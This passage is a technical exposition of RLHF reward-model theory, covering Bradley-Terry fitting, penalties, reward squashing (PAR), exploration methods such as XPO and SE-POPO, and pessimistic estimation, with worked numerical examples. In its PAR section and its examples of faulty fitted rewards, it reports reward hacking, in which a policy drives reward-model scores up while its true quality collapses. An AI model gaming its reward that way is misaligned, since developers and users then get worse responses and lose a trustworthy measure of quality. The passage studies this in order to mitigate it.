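
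The same estimate is the most probable weight vector given the data if each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1/λ. It also maximises the unpenalised likelihood among all weight vectors no longer than the estimate, so every penalised fit is also a restricted fit for some limit B. But the B that corresponds to a given λ depends on the data.

A penalty also biases the estimate differently, because it usually changes the estimate for every dataset, whereas a limit changes it only when the maximiser lies outside the limit. In the example with a true gap of 2 and ten comparisons, suppose the gap is a single weight. Eight, nine and ten wins give estimates of 0.90, 1.24 and 1.63 when λ = 1, and the average over all outcomes is 1.19. When λ = 0.1, the estimates are 1.31, 1.99 and 3.36, and the average is 2.08. This average is above 2 because the lighter penalty leaves most of the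 overestimation from ten straight wins in place, and in this example that overestimation outweighs the shrinkage.

Whether the shrinkage fades as data accumulate depends on how the developer scales the penalty. If λ is fixed and the log-likelihood is a sum over comparisons, the shrinkage tends to zero. Machine-learning code usually averages the loss instead, and adding a fixed penalty to an average is equivalent to using a λ that grows with the number of comparisons, so the shrinkage persists. For example, with a penalty of (0.1/2)θ² added to the average loss, the estimate of a true gap of 2 converges to 1.17.

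A centring penalty controls the level of the rewards. For each comparison it subtracts

c · (r(x, y) + r(x, y'))²

from the log-likelihood, where c > 0. This fixes the constant that comparisons leave undetermined, and the objective stays concave for linear rewards. It does not guarantee a maximiser, however. If each response has its own score and appears in only one comparison, scores of z/2 and −z/2 make the penalty zero for any gap z, so the gap can still grow without limit.

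The result changes when several pairs come from the same ranking. If we split a ranking of K responses into all its pairs, the centring penalties add up to

c · [(K − 2) · Σ r² + (Σ r)²],

where both sums run over the K rewards. With K = 2 the first term disappears and the penalty affects only the mean. With four to nine responses per prompt, as in the InstructGPT data, it would also penalise the size of the rewards. The same formula would then guarantee a finite maximiser and shrink the gaps. To avoid this, one could penalise only the square of the mean reward for each prompt.

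### Squashing the reward after the fit

Squashing happens after estimation, so it cannot give a separable dataset a maximiser or make the reward model more accurate. It changes what the policy learns from the model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a method called Preference as Reward (PAR), which trains the policy on

(1/M) · Σ_m s(r(x, y) − r(x, y_m)),

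where y_1 to y_M are responses from the reference policy. Each term is the reward model's predicted probability that y beats one reference response. The squashed reward lies between 0 and 1 and is highly sensitive to improvements when the policy is no better than the reference, but much less so when it is far ahead.

This changes the policy objective without changing the order of responses to one prompt. If M = 1 and two responses score 2 and 5 units above the reference response, their original gap of 3 multiplies the odds by e^30 at β = 0.1. Their squashed rewards are 0.881 and 0.993, and this gap of 0.11 multiplies the odds by only about 3. Squashing also changes priorities between prompts. Raising a response from 0 to 1 above the reference adds 0.23 to the squashed reward, while raising one from 4 to 6 adds only 0.016, although the second improvement is larger in the original units.

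Squashing also avoids the slope factor, because it converts reward gaps back into win probabilities. In the earlier example with 10,000 comparisons, the root-mean-square error in win probability was at most 0.063 for any R_max. For M = 1, the same bound applies to the squashed reward if the response and its reference come from the distribution of pairs that annotators compared. Training moves the policy away from that distribution, so the bound may stop holding as training proceeds.

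Fu and colleagues tested PAR on Gemma2-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model, with a reward model that ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model. These are the win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark after one pass over the training prompts, adjusted for response length:

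| Reward used in policy training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.1% |
| Cut to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid, centred on a high reference reward | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

With the original reward, the policy's scores from the reward model kept rising while the judge rated its responses much lower, a failure called reward hacking. The clipped reward was also bounded and did no better, so a bound alone is not enough, although a fixed ceiling did help in a separate test.

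Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to the critic, a second network that PPO trains to predict future reward, because it has difficulty when rewards are large. PAR helped less with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no critic, and this supports their explanation. Their theorem gives much weaker support. It bounds the variance of the total discounted reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, but γ was 0.999 in the experiments, so the bound is one million. The theorem also assumes that the reward at every step is below 1 in absolute value, but each step's reward includes a KL term that squashing does not limit.

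The limit that squashing puts on the ideal policy cannot explain the benefit either, because it is too loose. Squashed rewards differ by at most 1, so the KL-penalised optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by at most e^(1/β). This factor is about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and e^200 for β = 0.005, the value used in the main experiments.

PAR also prevented the collapse on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but made little difference on Qwen3-4B-Base, where training on the original reward was already stable. Fu and colleagues report that PAR improved the best checkpoint of a training run only a little. Its main benefit was keeping performance high for longer, which makes the choice of when to stop training less critical.

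### A bound does not stop memorisation

Bounding rewards does not prevent a flexible reward class from fitting noise. When every response appears in only one comparison and the class can score each one freely, a bound of R_max = 5 keeps the fitted reward gaps finite, but every recorded winner still scores 5 more than the loser. If every true gap is 1, 27% of the fitted gaps favour the worse response, and the root-mean-square error of the gaps is 4.6.

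This is not visible in the training loss, which is 0.007 per comparison. If new annotators judged the same pairs, the average loss would be 1.97, far worse than the 0.69 from predicting 50% every time. Lowering the limit to the true gap of 1 reduces the loss on new labels to 0.71, still slightly worse than predicting 50%. A penalty on size would shrink all the gaps equally and leave 27% of them with the wrong sign.

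The accuracy bound is consistent with this. When each response has its own score, the bound's complexity term log N grows in proportion to the number of responses, so log N/n does not shrink as comparisons accumulate.

### Choosing the limit

A tight limit gives a better guarantee if the true reward satisfies it. Each extra unit of R_max multiplies the slope factor by nearly e, so keeping the direct bound on reward gaps the same takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons. But if the limit is one unit too low, the error on the most lopsided pairs is at least 1, regardless of the number of comparisons. This favours looser limits as the dataset grows.

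The slope factor can also overstate the harm from a loose limit. Wang, Shah and Ravi prove that in a large enough league, the stretched and unrestricted estimators are identical with high probability. Once the limit no longer affects the fit, loosening it further worsens the guarantee but leaves the estimate the same. In the memorisation example, by contrast, every increase in the limit changes every fitted gap. A developer can therefore refit with a looser limit and see whether the rewards change. Wang, Shah and Ravi recommend overestimating B when it is unknown, because a value at or below the true one causes significant bias.

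Most theorems assume that the limit is known. The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues uses B and L, their limits on the norms of the weight and feature vectors, to calculate how far the true weights might be from the estimate. A developer therefore needs B to run the algorithm as well as to analyse it. Zhu and colleagues also require the weights to add up to zero. When each response has its own score, this removes only an arbitrary constant, but if the only features are accuracy and length, it prevents the model from rewarding both. Adding a dummy feature that is always zero removes this restriction, although it may increase the norm of the weight vector.

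The fitted rewards are easier to check than the true ones. We can compute the fitted gap for any pair of responses, and Huang and colleagues point out that V_max can be measured and controlled. R_max describes the annotators' true preferences, which we can only infer from their choices. If the true gap is 5 or less, the preferred response wins 450 comparisons in a row less than 5% of the time, so a run of that length would be evidence against R_max = 5. But few datasets contain hundreds of labels for one pair, and the assumption usually covers every possible response to every prompt.

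Careless answers make violations even harder to detect. If annotators choose at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, no response wins more than 95% of its comparisons in the long run. Given many labels of the same pair, a Bradley-Terry fit that ignores these random choices would estimate a gap of at most about 2.9, even if the true gap were 10.

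## Why large reward gaps are expensive to learn

Suppose response A is 9 units better than C and response B is 8 units better than C, so A is 1 unit better than B. If annotators compare A with B directly, A wins 73% of the time, and a majority of 11 votes picks the better response 95% of the time. If they compare each only with C, A wins 99.988% of the time and B wins 99.966%. If each round compares A with C once and B with C once, C wins a comparison in only about one in 2,180 rounds. When C does win, the loser is B 73% of the time, so each win for C is as informative as one direct vote between A and B. Matching the 11 direct votes therefore takes about 24,000 rounds, or 48,000 comparisons.

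Careless answers greatly increase the number of rounds that indirect comparison needs. If annotators choose at random 10% of the time, nearly all the defeats come from those random choices, and picking the better response with 95% reliability takes about 7 million rounds. Direct comparison needs only 15 votes, up from 11 without careless answers.

### The information in one comparison

If the true gap is z, the derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood with respect to the gap is 1 − s(z) when the better response wins and −s(z) when it loses. The average of its square is the Fisher information:

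s(z)(1 − s(z))² + (1 − s(z))s(z)² = s(z)(1 − s(z)) = s'(z).

The slope s'(z) is the weight p(1 − p) in Bong and Rinaldo's condition, and its reciprocal at z = R_max is the slope factor. When the number of comparisons n is large, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 1/√(n · s'(z)).

| True gap | Win rate | Information per comparison | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
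| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 20 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.105 | 38 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 602 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.00034 | 11,932 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 88,114 |

When the gap is large, a few comparisons are enough to learn which response is better, but learning the size of the gap takes many. The size matters in the example because the ranking of A and B depends on the difference between two large gaps.

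Intermediate responses greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to measure a large gap. Suppose three other responses divide the gap of 8 between B and C into four steps of 2. Measuring each step with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 152 comparisons, and the four errors combine to 0.5. The total is about 610 comparisons, instead of the 11,932 needed when comparing B and C directly. With steps of 2, the number of comparisons needed to measure a gap R to this accuracy grows like R² instead of e^R. But this requires knowing which responses lie in between and being able to request those comparisons.

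### Fixed datasets

A better estimator cannot recover information that an existing dataset lacks. Suppose A and B have each been compared with C 1,000 times, and we know that one of them is 9 units better than C and the other is 8 units better, but not which is which. There is a 63% chance that C never wins. The data are then the same in both cases, so no method can do better than guessing. Averaged over the two cases, any method therefore picks the worse of A and B at least 32% of the time.

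For gaps of R and R − 1, C wins in about 3.7 · e^(−R) of the rounds, so the number of comparisons needed grows like e^R. The direct accuracy bound, with its single slope factor, grows at the same rate. So no method can remove the exponential factor for every fixed dataset. Some datasets can need far fewer comparisons, for example if they compare A and B directly.

### Exploration when the learner chooses the pairs

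In online learning, an algorithm generates responses, gets a label, updates its policy and repeats. Theorists often measure its performance by regret, which is the gap between the best policy's value and the current policy's value, summed over all rounds. The algorithm could compare a short list of responses in a knockout tournament, but a language model has too many possible responses for that, so the algorithm has to choose which ones to try.

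Greedy sampling, as Wu and colleagues call it, refits the reward after each round and uses the best policy for that reward, with no special incentive to explore. Each round compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, regret grows only like log T over T rounds. This works because the KL penalty keeps each response's probability under every candidate policy at or above e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so the algorithm eventually tries it.

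Online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy and refits by DPO, can take a very long time to approach the best value. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) constructs a reference policy over only two possible responses for which online DPO can remain at least 1/8 short of the best value for ½ · e^(1/(8β)) rounds, or about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01. This is compatible with the logarithmic regret bound of Wu and colleagues for general preference models, because that bound contains a factor of e^(1/β), which is e^100 at this β.

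*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that the total regret of greedy sampling can stay below a fixed limit no matter how long the algorithm runs. Its conditions imply that any policy the algorithm might choose is either optimal or worse than optimal by at least some fixed amount. The analysis keeps each policy's probabilities within a factor of e^(2B/β) of the reference policy's, where B limits the size of the rewards. With B = 5 and β = 0.1, this factor is e^100, so the limit on regret may be large.

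Xie and colleagues avoid the exponential dependence on 1/β by adding an exploration bonus to DPO. Their algorithm, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ_i from the reference policy, then chooses the next policy to minimise

α · Σ_i log π(ỹ_i | x_i) − Σ_i log s(z_i(π)),

where z_i(π) is the gap that policy π implies in comparison i and α sets the strength of the bonus. The first sum lowers the probability of the reference responses, which moves probability towards others. It also has an interpretation in terms of rewards. Since β · log π(ỹ | x) equals r(ỹ) − β · log Z(x) plus a term that does not depend on π, the bonus favours reward functions for which β · log Z(x) − r(ỹ) is large. The quantity β · log Z(x) is the highest penalised reward that any policy can achieve on the prompt. The algorithm therefore leans towards rewards that promise a large improvement over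 the reference policy. If the promise is true, the new policy is good, and if it is false, the next comparisons help to correct it.

After T rounds, the shortfall of the best policy found is at most of order

(V_max + R_max) · e^(2R_max) · √(κ · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²T / T).

Here V_max is an upper bound on the implied reward β · log(π/π_ref) of any response, and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The coverability κ is the smallest number for which a single distribution gives every response at least 1/κ times the highest probability any policy in the class gives it. With two responses, κ is at most 2, no matter how small β is.

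The remaining exponential dependence is on the reward range. T must grow like e^(4R_max) to keep the shortfall fixed, so each extra unit of R_max multiplies the number of comparisons by about 55. Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the range "an intrinsic feature of the Bradley-Terry model" and observe that all earlier guarantees had it too. The example with C supports them for fixed datasets but does not settle the online case, because an online algorithm can stop comparing A and B with C.

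### SE-POPO

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats whether this exponential factor can be avoided as an open question, and answers it with an algorithm whose bound is polynomial in R_max. The paper attributes the factor to comparing the policy's responses with those of the reference policy. Once the policy is far ahead, it wins almost every comparison, and its good and excellent responses become as hard to distinguish as A and B were. Drawing both responses from the current policy would make the comparisons closer, but Xie and colleagues warn that this can stop the algorithm from exploring when β is small.

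SE-POPO (Self-Exploring Preference-Incentive Online Preference Optimization) keeps one comparison policy for a stage of T rounds, then replaces it with the policy learned in that stage. Each stage starts with the comparison policy fixed and runs a subroutine called POPO. In every round, POPO compares a response from the current policy with one from the comparison policy and chooses the reward function that maximises

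L(r) + α · G(r),

where G(r) is the probability, according to r, that the best policy for r beats the comparison policy. XPO's bonus keeps growing as a reward function promises more. G can never exceed 1, so a promised gap of 20 earns almost no more than a promised gap of 10.

Chen and colleagues first bound the regret in win probability. Let y* be the best response, y a response from the current policy and y' one from the comparison policy. The regret adds up P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y') over the rounds, and is at most of order

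√(dT · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ)) + βT · C_KL.

Here d is the number of features, |R| is the number of reward functions in the class, and C_KL is the KL divergence of the highest-reward policy from the reference policy. R_max does not appear, because the errors are still measured in win probability.

The next step converts them into reward. If y is at most 1 unit better than y', then

r*(x, y*) − r*(x, y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [P(y* beats y') − P(y beats y')].

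Take R_max = 10 and suppose y* is 9 units better than y'. If y is 1 unit better than y', it falls short of y* by 8 units of reward and by 0.27 in win probability against y'. The ratio of the reward gap to the probability gap is about 30, well below the permitted 200. If y is 8 units better than y', it falls short by 1 unit of reward but only 0.00021 in win probability, a ratio of about 4,700. The lemma excludes this second case, which causes the exponential factor.

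### Why each stage gains ground

Suppose y' is at most D units worse than the best response, where D is at least 2. If y is more than D − 1 units worse than the best, it is less than 1 unit better than y', so the lemma applies and y's win probability falls short by at least 1/(20 · R_max). If the average shortfall in win probability over the stage is η, this can happen at most 20 · R_max · η of the time. The rest of the time, y is within D − 1 units of the best, so the stage reduces the bound on the gap by one unit.

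After about R_max stages, the comparison response is within 1 unit of the best, except in a fraction of cases of order R_max² · η. No response can then be more than 1 unit better than it, so in the final stage the lemma covers everything outside those cases. Each exception costs at most R_max, which makes the total shortfall in reward of order R_max³ · η. If β is small enough to ignore the KL term, η is of order √(d · log|R|/T), apart from logarithmic factors. A shortfall of ε therefore takes about d · R_max⁶ · log|R|/ε² rounds per stage, and the whole algorithm needs

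d · R_max⁷ · log|R| / ε²

comparisons. The proof counts on a gain of only 1 unit per stage. A response that beats the comparison response 99% of the time is 4.6 units better, so fewer stages might be enough in practice.

Ignoring constants and the other factors, R_max⁷ is always smaller than XPO's e^(4R_max). At R_max = 5, they are about 78,000 and 485 million. But a bound with a single factor of e^(R_max) would be smaller than R_max⁷ when R_max is between about 1.2 and 21.5. At a gap of 21.5, the worse response wins about once in 2 billion comparisons. The polynomial rate resolves the theoretical question, but for realistic reward ranges, the algorithm's choice of informative opponents matters more.

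### What the theorem needs

The main theorem assumes that every candidate win probability is linear in d known features of the prompt and the two responses. A linear reward generally does not produce linear win probabilities, because the logistic function is curved. Giving each pair on a finite list its own feature always satisfies the assumption, but 100 responses to one prompt would then require 4,950 features.

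Chen and colleagues extend the result by replacing d with a coefficient that measures how well small errors on past comparisons limit the error on new ones. They do not bound this coefficient in terms of R_max, so for ordinary linear rewards or neural networks it could grow exponentially with R_max, even though the explicit factor is R_max⁷.

POPO also needs a stronger oracle than the estimation oracle, because its proof requires a global maximiser of the likelihood plus the bonus in every round. In addition, the fraction printed for the bonus weight α in the theorem appears to be inverted. It shrinks like 1/√T, but the proof leaves a term of 2T · log(|R|/δ)/α, which would then exceed T, the maximum possible regret. The stated bound follows if α grows like √T instead.

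The guarantee also applies to reward without a KL penalty, and it requires β to shrink faster than 1/√T. If β is fixed, the bound keeps a term of order R_max³ · β · C_KL however long the algorithm runs. For R_max = 5, β = 0.1 and C_KL = 20, this term is 250 before constants, but no policy can fall short by more than 5.

*Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) achieves polynomial dependence in a different way. It proves lower bounds for existing optimistic methods, though not for every possible algorithm, showing that their sampling rules can explore inefficiently. It then proposes an algorithm that targets uncertainty in the reward differences most relevant to improving the policy. The algorithm's regret is of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), which is close to √T when β is small, and is polynomial in all the parameters. The result covers a finite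 list of responses without varying prompts, and leaves open whether the dependence on the reward range can be improved.

### Experiments with Llama-3-8B

Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three iterations with each of three methods. A separate preference model supplied the labels. These are the results after the third iteration:

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
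|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1 | 8.28 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2 | 8.21 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1 | 8.39 |

Chen and colleagues report no uncertainty for these scores. Xie and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment with XPO, caution that a different random seed can change win rates by 3 to 4 percentage points. SE-POPO's leads over XPO are smaller than that, at 1.9 points on AlpacaEval and 0.3 points on held-out prompts. Chen and colleagues also chose the bonus weights for both exploratory methods by their performance on AlpacaEval, which makes that benchmark a less independent test.

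The experiment drew both responses from the current policy, so it did not test the staged comparison policy. It also used a simplified bonus that only discourages responses already sampled, and it set the bonus's weight to zero in the third iteration. The results therefore compare different bonuses over two iterations and provide no evidence about how the number of comparisons grows with R_max.

A separate, more relevant test varied the opponent. Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO without a bonus, drawing either both responses from the current policy or one from the current policy and one from the initial model. After three iterations, the model trained with both responses from the current policy beat the initial model 91.2% of the time, and the other beat it 89.4% of the time. The paper lists their average rewards as −2.63 and −0.02 respectively, but this contradicts the accompanying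 text. The two entries are probably swapped, because the main results give −0.02 for ordinary iterative DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy. If so, a difference of less than 2 points in win rate corresponds to a difference of 2.6 in average reward, as expected when both models beat the initial model about 90% of the time.

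## Why an accurate fit can still choose bad responses

Suppose annotators compare responses A and B 10,000 times, but compare C with A only once. A is truly 1 unit better than B and 2 units better than C. Suppose C wins its one comparison, which has a 12% chance of happening. If each response has its own score and the gap between any two compared responses is capped at 5, the maximum-likelihood fit places C 5 units above A. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward always chooses C, and gets 2 units less true reward than if it chose A.

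The fit is still accurate on average over the comparisons. Its estimate of the reward gap between A and C is off by 7 units, but that pair accounts for only one of the 10,001 comparisons. The root-mean-square error over all comparisons is about 0.07 in the reward gaps and below 0.01 in the win probabilities. The estimation oracle also worked correctly, since no permitted reward function has a higher likelihood. Another 10,000 comparisons between A and B would reduce the average error further, but the policy would still choose C.

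The 12% chance of failure grows with the number of rarely compared responses. With 20 responses like C, each compared once with A, at least one beats A in 92% of datasets. A policy that maximizes the fitted reward will then choose one of these responses over A.

### A case where maximum likelihood keeps failing

Zhu and colleagues prove that this problem can persist however large the dataset becomes. Their Theorem 3.9 uses one prompt, four responses and a linear reward with true weights (−1, 0.1, 0.9):

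| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | n − 1 with response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | n − 1 with response 1, one with response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | One with response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | None |

Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so their comparisons determine the second weight. Only the comparison between responses 2 and 3 gives evidence about the first weight. Response 2 is 1 unit worse than response 3 but wins 27% of the time. When it wins, the fit normally makes the first weight positive, which places response 1 above response 4 and response 2 above response 3. The greedy policy, which always takes the response with the highest fitted reward, then chooses response 1 or 2, whose true reward is at least 1 unit below that of response 4.

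According to the theorem, the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. One step of the printed proof requires n above 500, but the claim also holds for smaller datasets. When response 2 beats response 3, the first weight is positive unless response 1 has won more than 80% of at least six comparisons with response 2, in which case the limit on the size of the weights may force the first weight down. That exception has a probability of at most 14%, so the expected loss is at least 0.23 for every n above 1. It approaches 0.27 as n grows.

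### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data. It uses their accuracy lemma for linear rewards, with fitted weights θ̂ and true weights θ*. Let W be the average of d_i d_iᵀ over the comparisons, where d_i is the feature difference in comparison i. Let f² be the right-hand side of the lemma. The method has three steps.

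1. Form the confidence set of all permitted weights θ with (θ − θ̂)ᵀ(W + λI)(θ − θ̂) ≤ f². It contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. Give each policy π the lowest value of θ·(φ_π − v) over that set. Here φ_π is the average feature vector of the responses that π chooses, and v is a fixed reference vector.
3. Choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest.

If we ignore the limit on the size of the weights, the lowest value has a formula:

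θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · √((φ_π − v)ᵀ(W + λI)⁻¹(φ_π − v)).

The first term is the fitted advantage of the policy over the reference, and the second is a penalty for uncertainty. The penalty is large when few comparisons vary in the direction that separates the policy from the reference.

In the example with A, B and C, if we use A as the reference and allow any gap between C and A that gives C's single win a probability of at least 5%, C's pessimistic value is −2.9, the lowest gap allowed. B's pessimistic value is about −1.05, because its gap to A is known precisely. A's is 0, so the policy chooses A.

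To see why the method works in general, split the loss of the chosen policy into three differences: the true value of the best policy minus its pessimistic value, the pessimistic value of the best policy minus that of the chosen one, and the pessimistic value of the chosen policy minus its true value. The second cannot be positive, because the chosen policy has the highest pessimistic value. If θ* is in the confidence set, the third cannot be positive either, because a minimum over the set cannot exceed the value at θ*. This leaves only the amount by which the method underrates the best policy, which is at most

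2f · √((φ_π* − v)ᵀ(W + λI)⁻¹(φ_π* − v)),

where π* is the best policy. The square root is the coverage coefficient. For a greedy policy, the third difference would be the fitted value of the chosen policy minus its true value, which is 7 units for C in the example. A guarantee for greedy choice therefore needs coverage of every policy that the fit might favour, while pessimism needs coverage of the best one. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same argument guarantees that the method does nearly as well as any other policy that they do cover.

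When only a fraction q of the n comparisons vary in the relevant direction, the coefficient is about 1/√q. The bound is then the same as it would be with qn comparisons that all vary in that direction. For example, 10,000 comparisons with q = 1% give the same bound as 100 such comparisons.

Coverage depends on feature differences, so a response can be well covered without appearing in the data. In the four-response case, response 4 differs from response 3 exactly as response 1 differs from response 2. With response 3 as the reference, response 4's coverage coefficient is close to 1. One comparison cannot determine the sign of the first weight, so the pessimistic values of responses 1 and 2 are negative. The method chooses response 3 or 4, loses at most 0.1, and settles on response 4 as n grows.

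This success depends on the choice of the reference vector v, however. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data, which in their example belongs to response 2. The pessimistic value of response 2 is then 0, and those of responses 3 and 4 are negative, because the confidence set includes weights that make both of them worse than response 2. The method therefore chooses response 1 or 2 regardless of the outcome of the single comparison, and always loses at least 1 unit, whereas the greedy policy loses about 0.27 on average. The upper bound still holds, but the coverage coefficient is now about √n, which cancels the improvement from additional data. Subtracting v can change a pessimistic policy because the penalty depends on v, so Zhu and colleagues' remark that it leaves the policy unchanged is true only of a greedy policy.

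Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. If the coverage coefficient may be as large as Λ, every method loses at least a constant times Λ · √(d/n) on some problem, where d is the number of features. This holds when d exceeds 6, Λ is at least 2 and n is at least of order dΛ². The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. For each prompt, a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons are between the first and third responses, and the rest are between the second and third. The first response may be slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and too few comparisons involve it to show which. Pessimism is therefore optimal up to a constant in its dependence on d, n and Λ. The rewards in this construction are small, so it does not show whether the slope factor in the upper bound is necessary.

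### Confidence sets for general reward classes

The ellipsoid around θ̂ makes sense only for linear rewards. Zhan and colleagues replace it with the set of all reward functions r in the class that satisfy

L(r) ≥ L(r̂) − ζ,

where the margin ζ is a constant times log(N(1/n)/δ) and N is the bracketing number. This set has the two properties that the proof needs. It contains the true reward with high probability, because no candidate is likely to exceed the truth's log-likelihood by more than about log(N/δ). Every member is also accurate on the compared pairs, because the earlier bound on win probabilities applies to any function whose likelihood is close to the maximum. For a finite class with ζ = log(N/δ), the bound on the summed squared Hellinger distance is only 1.5 times as large for an arbitrary member as for r̂ itself.

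The method then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case advantage over a reference distribution of responses. In the example with A, B and C, a margin of 3 allows C to be up to 3.0 units worse than A after its single win, so with A as the reference, the method chooses A. C would have to win five comparisons in a row before the method chose it instead. If C is truly 2 units worse than A, that happens in about one of every 40,000 sets of five comparisons.

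Their coverage coefficient compares two errors for each candidate reward function. The numerator is the amount by which the candidate underrates the target policy's advantage over the reference distribution, and the denominator is its root-mean-square error in the gaps between compared responses. The coefficient is the largest such ratio over the class, or zero if no candidate underrates the target. The target policy's advantage in true reward over the chosen policy is at most of order

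coverage coefficient · slope factor · √(log(N(1/n)/δ)/n).

The coefficient is zero when the target policy is the reference distribution. Zhan and colleagues therefore recommend using the distribution that produced one side of the recorded pairs as the reference. With high probability, the chosen policy is then at least as good as that distribution. The coefficient also depends on the reward class. For linear rewards, a version computed from the recorded pairs is never larger than the coefficient of Zhu and colleagues. If the class contains every possible function, the coefficient can be as large as the square root of the largest ratio of a response's probability under the target policy to its probability in the data.

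That ratio can be very large for long responses. If each of 100 words is only 10% more likely under the target policy than in the data, the whole response is 1.1^100, or about 14,000, times as likely. Zhan and colleagues prove that covering each step separately is not enough. When annotators compare whole sequences of actions, there are problems in which the data cover every step well but any method still has a loss that does not shrink with more comparisons. The annotators' choices depend on total rewards, and a total may not show which step the reward came from.

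When annotators compare single actions instead, Zhan and colleagues give a guarantee for a greedy policy without pessimism. The guarantee assumes that near-ties between the best action and the others are rare. It also requires more coverage, since the data must include the best actions and pair them with the full range of alternatives. In the opening example, annotators would have to compare A with C often enough to correct the lucky win.

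### What a KL penalty changes

The greedy policies above have no KL penalty. With a KL penalty of weight β, training on the faulty reward in the opening example multiplies the reference policy's odds of C against A by e^(5/β). If the reference policy produces C once in 10,000 responses and otherwise produces A and B equally often, the trained policy produces C 2% of the time at β = 1, 80% of the time at β = 0.5 and almost always at β = 0.1. The penalty therefore limits the damage only if β is large enough relative to the fitted reward gap between C and A.

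Wu and colleagues use this limit to prove a guarantee for greedy sampling on a fixed dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1, any policy the method could return gives each response at most e^(1/β) times its reference probability. A dataset that covers the reference policy therefore also covers all those policies, with a loss of precision that depends on β.

The penalty also makes small errors cheaper. The shortfall of a policy π in the penalised objective is β · KL(π ‖ π_r*), where π_r* is the best policy for the true reward. If π_r* gives two responses equal probability and the fitted gap between them is wrong by a small amount e, the shortfall is about e²/(8β). Without a penalty, choosing the wrong response costs the full gap between them. Since the average squared error shrinks like 1/n, the guarantee of Wu and colleagues needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε for a shortfall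 of ε, instead of 1/ε². The exact requirement is

n ≥ (6/β) · e^(2/β + 1) · C_ref · log(N/δ)/ε,

where N is the number of reward functions in the class. The coefficient C_ref is the largest ratio between the probability that the reference policy produces a pair of responses and the probability of that pair in the data. If the reference policy generated the data, C_ref is 1. Wu and colleagues define the coefficient with the empirical frequencies of the recorded responses, which would make it infinite whenever the reference policy can produce a response that the dataset lacks. Their proof, however, uses the distribution that generated the pairs, and C_ref has to be read that way for language models.

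With C_ref = 1, log(N/δ) = 20 and ε = 0.01, the requirement is about 240,000 comparisons at β = 1, 3.6 million at β = 0.5 and 160 trillion at β = 0.1. The factor of 2 lost in the accuracy lemma would raise these numbers somewhat. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Their simulations do not test this, because they use β = 1, six possible responses and new comparisons in every round. In those simulations, greedy sampling had only slightly higher total regret than methods with an exploration bonus.

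The guarantees for a fixed dataset differ as follows:

| Guarantee | Choice of policy | What the data must cover | Comparisons for a shortfall of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Lowest reward over an ellipsoid of weights | Average features of the best policy, relative to v | Proportional to 1/ε² |
| Zhan and colleagues, whole responses | Lowest reward among functions with nearly maximal likelihood | The target policy, relative to a reference distribution | Proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors |
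| Wu and colleagues | Best KL-penalised policy for the fitted reward | Every pair that the reference policy can produce | Proportional to 1/ε |

The result of Wu and colleagues does not contradict Theorem 3.9, which has no KL penalty. As β approaches zero, the penalised objective approaches plain reward, but the factor e^(2/β) grows without bound and makes the guarantee useless.

A penalty alone would not fix the four-response case, though. Suppose β = 1 and the reference policy chooses all four responses equally often. If response 2 wins its comparison with response 3, the greedy KL-penalised policy gives responses 1 and 2 about 80% of the probability for large n, while the best policy gives them 27%. The greedy policy scores about 0.6 below the best policy on the penalised objective, and more data of the same kind would not help. The guarantee does not apply because the data never include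 response 4, which makes C_ref infinite.

Pessimism is hard to implement exactly for neural networks, so Zhu and colleagues offer their analysis as a theoretical reason for the KL penalty used with InstructGPT. But the penalty measures distance from the reference policy, regardless of which responses annotators compared. It can substitute for pessimism when the compared pairs come from the reference policy or a similar one. If the pairs come from a very different model, a policy can stay close to its reference and still produce responses for which the comparisons provide little evidence.

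### Measured over-optimisation

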